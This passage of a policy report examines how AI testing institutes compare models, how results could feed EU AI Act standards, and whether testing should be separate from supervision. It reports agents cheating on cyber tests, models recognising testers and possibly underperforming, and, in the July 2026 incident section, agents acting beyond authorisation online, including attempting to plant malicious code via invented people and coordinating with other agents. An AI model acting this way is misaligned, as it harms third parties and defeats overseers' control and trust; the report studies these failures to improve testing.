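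In May 2026, CAISI (2026) published a broader comparison of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, with three American models. CAISI chose nine benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) in five fields before seeing any results. Two of the benchmarks were not public. CAISI also controlled the token budgets and the software through which the models worked. To check that it was running DeepSeek's model properly, it first reproduced one of the scores DeepSeek had published.

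| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (public science questions) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (public programming tasks) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges selected by CAISI) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench (CAISI's unpublished programming tasks) | 78% | 60% | 44% |

CAISI combined the nine benchmarks using a method from educational testing that treats a model's chance of solving a task as 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)), where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. CAISI then found the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. On its scale, a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, each give or take 28, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high.

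CAISI put DeepSeek about eight months behind the best American models. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, the lag looked more like two months. Leaked questions could explain part of that difference. The easiness of the public tests could too, because when every model scores above 90%, their scores differ by less than 10 points.

AISI tested only cyber tasks and got yet another figure. It found that DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag depends on which tasks are tested, so a government that quotes it in months should also name the tasks.

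NIST published an earlier comparison, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, in September 2025. CAISI tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks, and the American models did better in nearly every category, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. CAISI did this work under a government plan that ordered federal evaluations of foreign AI, so a reader might fairly suspect that it favoured the American models. Fixing the benchmarks in advance partly addresses that suspicion, but CAISI still chooses which benchmarks to include.

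### The British cyber range of December 2026

A cyber range is a simulated computer network that a model has to break into by itself. The British institute AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* on 1 December 2026, reporting on its hardest range so far. The range, called Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company that does sensitive research. AISI had planted a weak route for models to find in earlier ranges, but not in this one.

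AISI tested three OpenAI models. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that ran to the end, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A fault in the computing infrastructure cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth attempt, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Reporting the lost run was right, because a tester who may discard runs without saying so can improve any score. Twelve successes out of twelve are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%, but luck can't plausibly explain the difference from GPT-5.6 Sol.

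Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Headlines featured the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some compared that time with the five months AISI had spent building the range. As Thesis9 pointed out, this compares the time needed to pass a test with the time needed to write it, and does not show how long a human attacker would take.

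The test conditions, most of which AISI stated itself, limit what follows from the result:

- AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result does not describe what a member of the public can get the models to do.
- The network had automated protection but no security staff watching it. One standard Windows defence was off because it did not work well in the simulation.
- The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users.
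- A configuration error let the models reach protected internal services from their starting machine, without first breaking into the outer computers.
- The models had no internet access.

The first four conditions made the attack easier in at least some respects, and the last probably made it harder. AISI described the result as "a floor, not a ceiling", because better tools, a larger budget or human guidance could all have improved it. That is fair for this network, but the result doesn't establish a minimum for attacks on real companies with staff on watch, since AISI did not test whether the models could avoid detection. Because of the configuration error, it is also unclear how well the models would have broken in from outside. In the next version, AISI plans to test breaking in separately from attacking within the network, with one starting point outside and one inside.

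OpenAI had rated both Astra models "Critical", and AISI's report gives outsiders independent evidence that supports this rating. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" if, among other things, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) dates the test of GPT-6.2 Astra to 10 to 13 November, before the model's release. AISI has not yet tested other companies' models on the range, so the result does not show whether OpenAI is ahead of them.

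### What can make a result misleading

Leaked test items are the most familiar problem. If the questions or their answers are in the training data, a model may be recalling the answers instead of working them out. The usual remedy is to keep some questions secret, as CAISI did, and to replace them regularly. Agents can also cheat during the test, for example by looking for the answer in files they were not supposed to open. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating can't be detected from the score alone, so someone has to read the record of what the agent did or have software flag the suspicious parts.

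A low score may also mean that the testers did not bring out the model's full ability. Testers call this work elicitation, and it includes writing good instructions, providing suitable tools and allowing enough computing. AISI has found that raising the computing limit changes both a model's measured ability and the apparent speed of progress. It acknowledged that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded on Zero Energy with more time or different instructions. One remedy is to run the test at several computing limits and publish how the score rises. If the score is still rising at the highest limit, it reflects that limit as much as the model's ability. Tests of consumer products should instead use the conditions consumers have.

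Models may also behave differently when they can detect that they are being tested. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in a closed test environment had identified the institute by name and worked out who one of its human operators was, despite AISI's precautions. An agent with this information could behave better than usual or hide what it can do. Testers can remove identifying details, make the tasks resemble ordinary use and compare the results with records of real use. They can also look for signs of deliberate underperformance, and AISI has run an exercise to evaluate ten methods for detecting it. These measures do not give certainty, so a finding that a model did not do something dangerous is weaker evidence than a finding that it did. For ordinary chatbots, the institute should take the simpler precaution of using accounts that the provider cannot recognise, in case the provider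 treats testers differently from other customers.

A model's test results can vary greatly with the language of the questions. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. An English-only test would have missed most of the censorship, so a Dutch or German institute cannot assume that English results hold for its own public. Translating an English test helps only a little with consumer law, because the right answer depends on the country as well as the language. Having native speakers write the questions from scratch works better. If the institute also wants to know whether the language itself causes errors, it needs a second set of questions with the same content in both languages. Institutes from several countries have run joint tests in many languages for this purpose.

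The last problem is that the product may change without notice. If a provider updates its chatbot halfway through a two-week test, the score combines results from two different products. The institute can reduce this risk by testing all the chatbots over the same few days, mixing the order of the questions, and repeating a small fixed set of questions at the start and end. A sudden change in the answers to the fixed set suggests an update. Rerunning that set after publication is also a quick way to check whether the results still hold.

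### When a test causes harm outside the laboratory

In July 2026, AI agents in a test at the British institute acted on the open internet without authorisation. AISI was comparing two cyber ranges by running seven models on them, 122 runs in all. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a publicly used software project and invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that the actions caused harm, though it acknowledged that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases.

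AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access to download tools, so they did not break out of a closed environment. It had also switched off the developers' misuse filters to see the agents' full ability. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task appear to have no solution within the permitted limits. But agents also overstepped in runs with sound instructions, so the mistake cannot fully explain their behaviour. Nobody was watching the test as it happened. The activity began on 25 July, and AISI noticed it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. AISI then stopped all the runs within an hour.

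The incident also damaged the measurements, because statistics on repeated runs assume that one run does not affect the next. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same task, and later agents found and used what it had left behind.

AISI has since said that it will grant internet access only where it is justified for a test, monitor tests in real time and check that each task can be solved by the intended route. An agent without internet access may do worse than a real attacker's agent would, but an institute that tests dangerous abilities has to accept some loss of realism, because a test that escapes its controls might hurt people who never agreed to take part. Comparing chatbots' answers on consumer law carries almost none of this risk, so an institute could start there while it builds the security that agent tests need.

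In *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, Wählisch (2026) recommends that the institute, which Germany decided to create in June 2026, have strict controls on outside access, continuous monitoring and an independent process for reviewing serious incidents. AISI discovered and investigated its own incident, then said it intended to have METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, carry out an independent review.

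## How test results reach standards and rules

A testing institute's finding has no legal force of its own. It can change the rules only if someone with the power to write them acts on it or on the method behind it. The AI Act provides eight ways for this to happen.

| Route | What evidence could change | Who decides | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks and measurement methods (Article 15(2)) | How providers measure accuracy and robustness | Nobody formally; the Commission encourages others to develop them | No deadline |
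| Harmonised standards (Article 40) | The technical detail of the high-risk requirements | National standards bodies approve the text; the Commission decides whether to cite it | More than three years for the first |
| Common specifications (Article 41) | The same detail, where standards are missing or inadequate | The Commission, with a committee of member states | No deadline |
| High-risk list (Article 7) | Which uses in Annex III count as high-risk | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Preparation, then three to six months for objections |
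| Systemic-risk criteria (Article 51) | The computing threshold, benchmarks and indicators | As for the high-risk list | As for the high-risk list |
| Codes of practice (Article 56) | How providers of general-purpose models carry out their duties | Independent experts draft with the AI Office; the Commission assesses the result | About ten months for the first |
| Guidelines (Article 96) | How the Commission reads the Act | The Commission | Varies, and deadlines slip |
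| Periodic review (Article 112) | The Act itself | The Commission proposes; Parliament and the Council legislate | Yearly for the high-risk list and the bans; wider reviews in 2028 and 2029 |

### Lists, thresholds, codes and guidelines

The Commission can change the high-risk list and the systemic-risk criteria by delegated act, a rule it adopts under a power the legislators have given it. According to the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. The Commission also needs time to prepare the act before this period starts.

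Article 7 lets the Commission add a use only within the areas that Annex III already names, and only if the risk is at least as great as that of the uses already listed. The Commission may consider complaints to national authorities and other reports of harm, so it could also consider an institute's results. For example, the list already includes programs that price life and health insurance. If an institute showed that programs pricing home insurance discriminate just as badly, the Commission would have evidence for adding them. Companion chatbots fit none of the areas well, so listing them would probably take a new law.

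Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is presumed to have the most advanced capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Comparative testing could show that this threshold no longer identifies the right models, for instance because models trained with a tenth of the computation perform equally well. The Commission could then change the threshold or add benchmarks. It can also designate a single model, based partly on benchmark results, which should be faster than changing the general criteria.

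Codes of practice can change without a legislative procedure. The AI Office may invite national authorities to help draft them, and independent experts can contribute. But codes are weaker than standards. According to the recitals in the Council of the European Union's *Outcome of the European Parliament's first reading* (2026), codes have limited legal effect and give no presumption of conformity, although a provider may rely on one that the Commission has found adequate.

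Guidelines are in principle the quickest route, since the Commission can issue them without anyone's approval, but they do not bind the courts. Even so, the Commission missed its deadline of 2 February 2026 for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance* reports that this was the second missed deadline for the same document. The guidelines were still a draft in June, according to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026).

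The periodic review has the widest scope and is usually the slowest route. Every year the Commission must consider whether the high-risk list and the bans need changing. It must report by August 2028 on whether Annex III needs new areas, and by August 2029 on the Act as a whole. It must take into account the findings of the other EU institutions and of "other relevant bodies or sources", so an institute can send in its results, though the Commission need not follow them.

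### How a harmonised standard comes about

Harmonised standards are the most important route for high-risk systems. The Commission sends a request to CEN and CENELEC, two European standardisation organisations that handle AI through a joint committee, JTC 21. Experts join the committee through national standards bodies such as Germany's DIN. They write a draft in which "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. An annex links each requirement to the article of the Act it supports. The draft then goes to public enquiry, where anyone may comment.

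The European Commission checks the finished standard and, if satisfied, publishes its reference in the Official Journal. It does not write the technical content. In its February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, it said that it could not interfere with the substance of a standard that followed the procedure and matched the law.

An institute could send staff to JTC 21 through the national standards body, comment during the enquiry or, once the standard is cited, test products that follow it. If many of those products still treated older applicants unfairly, the institute's government could lodge a formal objection, and the Commission would have to decide whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. The formal objection makes the most direct use of comparative testing, because the institute would be measuring whether the standard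 works.

The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to write common specifications itself. It said it might fill gaps with guidance, and would reconsider if the finished standards failed its assessment.

### Where JTC 21 stands

CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 in June 2021. The Commission first requested standards in 2023, before the Act was law, and revised the request in 2025 to match the final text. By July 2026 the committee had published 18 documents and was working on 35 more, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026). Those totals are a poor measure of progress on standards for the AI Act, since the published documents include a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists.

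Only one standard written for the high-risk requirements appears to have been cited in the Official Journal. EN 18286 covers quality management, which includes how a provider organises responsibilities, documents its work and controls a product over its life. CEN and CENELEC approved it in June (CEN-CENELEC, *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*) and announced its publication in July (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). Digital Policy Alert recorded that it became applicable on 14 October, after the Official Journal published the Commission's decision. The standard gives companies a clear way to meet Article 17 of the Act, but a company can have excellent quality management and still sell an inaccurate tool for ranking CVs.

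The standards that would cover the ranker itself are further behind. The drafts on risk management (CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026)) and logging (CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026)) went to public enquiry in May 2026. The cybersecurity draft was due to reach that stage in August 2025 but reached it on 7 May 2026, and CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026) gives January 2027 as the planned publication date. In July, the standards on bias and data set quality were still drafts.

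The standards for accuracy and robustness, where an institute's measurements would help most, seem to be furthest from completion. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists accuracy as a separate project begun on 4 August 2026, and DIN gives the same date for robustness. Earlier drafts may have covered some of the same material, but the committee has only 16 months from that start date until the requirements begin to apply to systems that rank CVs.

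### How the delay moved the law

In February 2025 about a dozen Commission officials reviewed every draft standard. They found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together and what each one should cover. Using an existing international standard on AI management, ISO/IEC 42001, might have saved time, but the Commission rejected it for this purpose because its concept of "risk" was fundamentally different from the Act's.

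CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures that October. They asked JTC 21 to form a small expert group to finish the six most delayed drafts, and allowed standards to skip the separate final vote after a successful enquiry. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) set the last quarter of 2026 as the target. The cybersecurity standard is already scheduled for publication after that. CMS reported that several committee members warned that the shortcut could undermine consensus.

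The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), published in November, then proposed changing the Act so that the start of the high-risk rules would depend on whether standards or other support were available. Parliament and the Council accepted late standards as a reason to postpone the rules, but preferred the fixed dates now in the Act. Companies now know when the rules start, but if the standards are delayed again, they will have to comply without them.

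The Omnibus also gave the standardisation organisations more work by requiring the Commission to request standards that help companies meet the AI Act and existing product laws together, for example for AI in a medical device. Meanwhile, JTC 21 had paused new projects outside the Commission's request until the public enquiries were over, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025). An institute with a promising new test might therefore have to wait before work on a standard for it could begin.

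### Why a laboratory's test is not yet a standard method

The Commission assesses standards against a checklist agreed with CEN-CENELEC. Tests must be reproducible and allow an objective check of whether a product meets the legal requirement, and the text must leave no room for arbitrary choices. Few AI tests would meet these criteria today. For example, only the British institute can run its Zero Energy cyber range, and the first results came from a version with a configuration error.

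Defining what a test measures is the first of several steps in making it a standard method. For a CV ranker, "accuracy" could mean the share of suitable applicants it finds or the share of applicants it recommends who are suitable. Improving one can make the other worse, so a standard must also specify how to measure each, how to balance them and which combinations are acceptable. These choices can change how products rank against each other.

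The next step is to write instructions that an outsider could follow. For an AI test, these would specify every choice that an institute otherwise makes for itself, from the product's settings to how answers are marked. Laboratories also need a reference to check their work against. An AI testing laboratory could download an open-weight model that never changes and see whether its test produces the expected score, much as a chemist can use a purchased sample with a known concentration. Finally, several laboratories have to run the test independently and compare results.

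This is called pre-normative research because it comes before the standard, or norm. It belongs to metrology, the science of measurement, and national metrology laboratories have long done it in other fields. France has made its national metrology laboratory a member of its testing institute. For AI, Article 15(2) of the Act, as quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, requires the Commission to work with metrology and benchmarking authorities to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. The European Commission's *Recital 74* adds that the Commission should work with international partners. Nobody has to use the resulting benchmarks and methods, but a standards committee can adopt a method that already works.

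*The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (2026) looks at the same gap in companies' own tests. It argues that regulators need shared infrastructure to turn isolated test data from self-assessments, regulatory sandboxes and notified bodies into usable signals. The same seems true of public testing, since a committee could compare very little if ten institutes reported their results in ten incompatible formats.

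### Two laboratories and a pass mark of 90%

ISO 5725, the international standard on the accuracy of measurement methods, distinguishes two kinds of variation in test results. Results vary when one laboratory repeats a test on the same product under the same conditions, and they vary more when different laboratories follow the same written method, because each does some things slightly differently.

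Suppose a group of laboratories tests one CV ranker with an identical set of questions. The standard deviation, a measure of typical spread, is 1.5 points within a laboratory and 2.0 points between laboratories. The variances, which are the squares of these figures, add up, so the reproducibility standard deviation is:

√(1.5² + 2.0²) = √6.25 = 2.5 points

The difference between two laboratories' results varies more than either result alone, by a factor of √2. If the errors follow a normal distribution, 95% of such differences will be smaller than:

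1.96 × √2 × 2.5 ≈ 6.9 points

Two competent laboratories can therefore report 87% and 93% for the same product, and neither need have made a mistake.

Suppose a standard sets a pass mark of 90%. The table shows how often the laboratories would make the wrong pass or fail decision, or contradict each other. The true score here is the average that a very large number of laboratories would find.

| True score | Chance that one laboratory fails the product | Chance that two laboratories disagree |
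|---|---|---|
| 88% | 79% | 33% |
| 90% | 50% | 50% |
| 92% | 21% | 33% |
| 94% | 5% | 10% |

A product with a true score of 92% should pass but fails about one test in five, and a product with a true score of 88% should fail but passes just as often. A provider allowed to choose its laboratory could keep trying laboratories until one passes its product.

The standard could require more certainty. A product would then need a measured score of about 94% to show with 95% confidence that its true score is at least 90%. A supervisor would need a result under about 86% to show with the same confidence that the true score is below 90%. A single test result between 86% and 94% would establish neither. If the provider's own laboratory found 91% and the supervisor's found 87%, the supervisor would have a poor basis for an order, and the company would presumably challenge it.

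The rule for handling this uncertainty determines who bears the risk of a wrong result. If the provider must reach 94%, many adequate products will stay off the market. If the supervisor may act only below 86%, it will be unable to act against a product with a true score of 87% about two times in three. If a standard gives a pass mark without saying which rule applies, whoever runs the test makes that choice.

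Repeating the test in one laboratory helps little. Four runs reduce the standard deviation from 2.5 to 2.1 points, and no number of runs can reduce it below 2.0, because the laboratory's own peculiarities affect every run. One run in each of four laboratories costs about the same and reduces it to 1.25 points. Finding out why the laboratories differ is better still. If clearer instructions cut the spread between laboratories from 2.0 points to 0.5, two laboratories' results would normally differ by no more than 4.4 points instead of 6.9.

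These figures are invented. Nobody could supply real ones for most AI tests, because producing them requires a trial with a fair number of laboratories. National institutes could run such a trial together. The work would be less interesting than testing the newest model, but without it a committee cannot set an enforceable pass mark.

### The missing example

There seems to be no documented case yet of a public institute's test changing a standard, guideline or rule under the AI Act.

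The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, comes closest to connecting test results with standards and rules. It has published six studies with methods and benchmarks for general-purpose models. MLex's *AI model developers see EU rules become clearer with scientific studies* reported that these could shape how the Commission enforces the Act, but not that they have. The centre also contributed expert comments to a review of the draft standards in February 2025, but the Commission's account does not link any change in a draft to a test.

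The Omnibus added the two bans on AI-generated sexual material less than two years after the Act entered into force, which is fast by EU standards. The recitals justify the bans by the widespread use of such AI and cite no measurements from a testing institute, so visible harm to many people was apparently enough to persuade legislators.

Evidence might also influence a standard without leaving a public trace. CEN and CENELEC share working documents only with the bodies that take part, so outsiders cannot see whose evidence led to which clause. An institute could partly solve this problem by publishing the test data it submits. CEN and CENELEC's copyright policy lets contributors keep using their own material, as long as that does not harm the use of the joint text.

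### Objections to putting tests into standards

Some critics think the science of AI testing is too new to base standards on. The Joint Research Centre's *AI benchmarking* (2025) supports their view. It reviews about 110 studies, and the European Commission summarised its findings as nine reasons to be cautious about benchmarks. One reason is that many benchmarks do not measure what they are supposed to measure. A standard built on such a benchmark would give companies legal protection for a meaningless score, and correcting the standard could take years.

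A standard can specify how to choose test cases, how many to use, what to record and how to report uncertainty, without fixing the benchmark questions or a pass mark. This works well for a stable problem such as age bias in CV rankers, but less well for the hacking ability of the newest models, where a test can become too easy within months. Codes of practice and guidelines suit those tests better, even though they carry less legal weight.

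Another objection is that industry dominates the committees. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies had too much influence in JTC 21 and that the public could not find out whom the experts worked for. The Commission answered that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts in a March 2025 survey. It also argued that companies have to take part because they have the technical knowledge and will use the standards.

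The survey is weak evidence that the committee is balanced. The Commission has no official figures, the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, and a headcount does not show who has time to write the drafts, which depends partly on money. The EU gives the consumer organisation ANEC about €1.37 million a year and the trade union confederation about €366,000 for standards work in all fields, not only AI. In April 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* still listed the committee's transparency as an open issue. The Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports that the inquiry ended on 25 November with a finding of no maladministration by the Commission, but this does not establish that the committee is balanced.

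A public institute could make standards committees a little more balanced. Its staff would have no product to defend, and they could bring measurements that consumer groups cannot afford to make. One or two public experts will not outvote an industry, but the committees work by consensus, and members would find good data hard to dismiss. The Commission says it has repeatedly urged national authorities to join.

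The last objection is that once a standard describes a test, developers will tune their products to pass it, which they can do without making the products any better in use. The usual defence is to keep the questions secret, but this conflicts with the Commission's demand for reproducible tests, because a provider cannot repeat a test it has not seen. Most providers of high-risk systems will also assess their own products, so they would have the questions anyway.

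A standard could avoid this problem by publishing the test method and requiring new test cases each time. For age bias, it would specify how to build pairs of matching applications, and each laboratory would write new pairs for new vacancies. A vendor that trains its ranker to treat both applications in every such pair equally has largely fixed the fault. Using different pairs would make results vary somewhat between laboratories, but a joint trial could measure that variation and the pass mark could allow for it. The Act also requires providers to state their product's accuracy in the instructions for use. An institute could buy the product and check the stated figure by running the published method on new cases.

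## Whether the testing body should be separate from the supervisor

A testing institute can give a standards committee good measurements only if it can test the products and models that matter, and access to the most capable models usually depends on the developer's goodwill. Germany has declared its new institute non-regulatory but has built it around two authorities with enforcement powers: the Bundesnetzagentur, the main AI supervisor, and the BSI, the federal cybersecurity office, which has its own powers in information security. Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, warn that an institute inside such authorities may struggle to get the confidential access it needs.

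### The argument from access

The usual argument for separation has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Useful testing needs confidential access, for example to a model before its release.
2. Developers mostly grant that access voluntarily.
3. Developers hold back from a body that can use what it learns against them.
4. The state should therefore keep testing separate from supervision.

Bitkom's *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)*, a position paper from the German digital industry association, asks the government to give a German AI security institute no regulatory mandate. Bitkom's members include nearly all the big international technology companies, which have an obvious interest in a testing body that cannot fine them. But Kira's *AI Security Institute* (2025), an entry in the German parliament's lobby register by a centre that studies AI risks, also calls for an independent scientific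 institute rather than a regulator.

### What each level of access allows a tester to find

Whether a test needs confidential access depends on the question.

| Level of access | What a tester can find out | What the tester still cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | How the finished product treats an ordinary customer | Which model version answered, and what the filters removed |
| Developer's programming interface | How one model version performs over thousands of runs with fixed settings | Abilities that the safeguards block |
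| Version with safeguards off | What the model could do for someone who got round the safeguards | How hard it is to get round them |
| Model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model | What happens inside the model as it answers, and whether more training brings out hidden abilities | The training data and the developer's own test results |
| Internal access | How the developer trained and tested the model, and how it uses models it has not released | Anything outside the agreed scope |

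Pre-release access refers to when an institute can test a model, so it can come at any of these levels. An institute that tests a model before release can still persuade the developer to delay the release or strengthen the safeguards. If it gets the same access a month after release, it can only warn people who already use the model.

Different levels of access suit different questions, so more access is not always better. To measure the risk from ordinary users, an institute has to attack the product as customers get it. It may still want the developer's consent, because terms of use can forbid attempts to get round safeguards.

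Many useful tests need no confidential information. The Dutch data protection authority compared chatbots as voting aids using their public versions, and an institute could buy accounts for twelve CV-ranking tools. It could also study an open-weight model without asking the developer. In *Beantwoording Kamervragen over het wereldwijd uitschakelen van Anthropic's Fable- en Mythos-modellen* (Aerdts, 2026), the Dutch state secretary for the digital economy told parliament that open models are coming close to the most advanced ones. She also attributed much of a model's capability to the software around it. An institute can build that software itself.

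Confidential access matters most for closed frontier models. The British institute could measure what OpenAI's newest models do to a hardened network only because OpenAI turned the safeguards off. Germany's institute is starting with the security and safety of advanced models, so it will need such access for much of its work. An institute that mainly tested consumer products would need it much less.

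### Who can refuse access

The AI Act gives testing institutes no right of access, and the AI Office can use its own right only for supervision. Newswav's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute* reports that the German government at first had no access to Mythos, a model that Anthropic held back because of its ability to find software flaws.

A developer's consent may not guarantee access either. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic switched off its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models after an American export-control decision. According to Aerdts, all users lost access, and the Dutch government had no advance notice. The restrictions have since ended. A Dutch or German institute could have a good relationship with a developer and still lose access to a model halfway through a test. Separating the institute from its national supervisor would not prevent that.

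For the foreseeable future, an institute will have to ask companies for access. A member state could try to make access compulsory by law, but this would be difficult for general-purpose models because the Act gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce its rules on them. The state could try to base such a law on national security, which remains a national responsibility, but this approach would be untested and the law would be hard to enforce against a company with no staff or computers in the country.

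### Whether enforcement powers put developers off

Pralle and colleagues explain how a developer's cooperation with the German institute could lead to action against the developer. The Bundesnetzagentur cannot enforce the rules for general-purpose models, but it may ask the Commission to use its powers where this is necessary and proportionate for the agency's work. A developer might fear that the agency would base such a request on something the developer had voluntarily shown the institute. The fear is reasonable, but the Commission would still have to decide to act.

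There is little direct evidence on how much this fear matters. No developer seems to have publicly cited a state body's enforcement powers as a reason for refusing it access. Germany's early lack of access to Mythos proves little, since Anthropic had given the model only to selected organisations. The British institute has no regulatory powers and gets good access, but it also has unusually skilled staff and plenty of computing power. Bitkom itself says developers give the institute access because its research is excellent and benefits them. If that is right, developers would turn away a weak institute even if it were strictly separate from the supervisor.

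In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave very deep access to outside evaluators that cannot fine a developer or stop a release, as the argument for separation predicts. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of the nonprofit METR access similar to that of its own employees. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed scope. But the companies also chose the evaluators and negotiated the terms, so the evaluators' lack of legal powers may not have been the main reason they gave this access.

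Anthropic compared the METR staff to resident bank examiners. Bank examiners work for the supervisor, and they see confidential files every day because the law requires banks to let them in. The comparison suggests that one body can have both deep access and enforcement powers once access is compulsory. Separating the testing body from the supervisor helps when access is voluntary, so a state would have less need to do it if the law changed to require access.

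A formally separate institute is still part of a state with other powers. The Dutch members of parliament who questioned Aerdts said that a jailbreak of Mythos, a way round its safeguards, had prompted the American action in June. If they are right, a government responded to a discovery about how a model fails by using export controls, which are unrelated to product supervision. A developer may worry as much about the security services or a trade ministry as about the AI supervisor.

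If all three premises hold, developers need assurance about where their information goes, but it doesn't quite follow that the institute must be a separate organisation. A department inside the supervisor might give them some assurance if it had its own staff and files and was legally banned from passing those files on. Nor would a separate institute reassure developers if it forwarded everything to the supervisor. Still, a promise of confidentiality is easier to believe from a separate organisation, because a developer can't easily see what happens between two departments.

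### The case for keeping testing and supervision together

A supervisor examining one CV-ranking tool and an institute comparing twelve both need people who can design a test, run it many times and recognise a misleading score. Such people are scarce and expensive. According to a report by the payroll company Rise, cited by Pralle and colleagues, pay for AI safety and alignment specialists has risen 45% since 2023. If a government can recruit only ten good testers, dividing them between two bodies may leave neither with enough to do the work.

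The German digital ministry used similar reasoning when it designed supervision under the AI Act. In a speech that the Bundesregierung (2026) published in March, the ministry said it wanted to use existing expertise and avoid creating duplicate structures or a new "AI super-authority". The concern about duplication also applies to the testing institute, although the ministry was not discussing it. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German technical inspection companies, wants the institute to connect research closely with practice. Its members would benefit commercially from test methods they could use in conformity assessment, but a laboratory that never deals with real inspections could easily develop methods nobody can apply.

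A more serious objection to separation is that a state body might find a grave hazard without the supervisor ever hearing of it. Wählisch points out that Germany has not established who may demand corrective action after a serious finding, or when the institute must involve the BSI, the Bundesnetzagentur or the AI Office. He warns that without such rules, the institute could produce impressive research that has no effect.

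An institute that relies on a developer's goodwill may also soften its criticism because it wants to test the next model. As Wählisch notes, the developer can mention the government's test in its own report without disclosing what the testers found or whether they thought its response was adequate. A supervisor that can compel access has less reason to stay on good terms with developers.

The choice depends on how much access the testing institute would lose if it had enforcement powers, and how many more faults developers would fix if the supervisor knew about them. The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose that one model in five has a serious fault, and that developers fix half of these faults when only the institute knows about them and nine out of ten when the supervisor knows too.

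| Arrangement | Models tested | Serious faults found | Faults fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate institute, complete confidentiality | 10 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| One body for testing and supervision | 6 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Separate institute with a duty to report serious danger | 9 | 1.8 | 1.6 |

A separate institute with complete confidentiality performs almost as well here as a single body, because its better access to models offsets its weaker enforcement. A separate institute that must report serious danger does best if the duty deters only one developer in ten from giving access. On these assumptions, the duty would still be worthwhile if the institute kept access to at least six of the ten models. Nobody has measured the real figures, and the developers that refuse access may be the ones with the worst models.

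The answer also depends on what the institute studies. Bitkom wants it to concentrate on national security, including cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI and mass manipulation, and to leave labour law, consumer protection, data protection and AI ethics to others. Wählisch reports that researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence want it to cover privacy and the use of AI in employment, healthcare and public services too. Separation is easiest to justify for Bitkom's narrower remit, which depends on confidential access to frontier models. The wider remit overlaps much more with the supervisor's work, and often requires only products that testers can buy. A state that wants both could keep its frontier-model testers separate and let its product testers share staff and equipment with the supervisor.

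### Germany, France and the Netherlands

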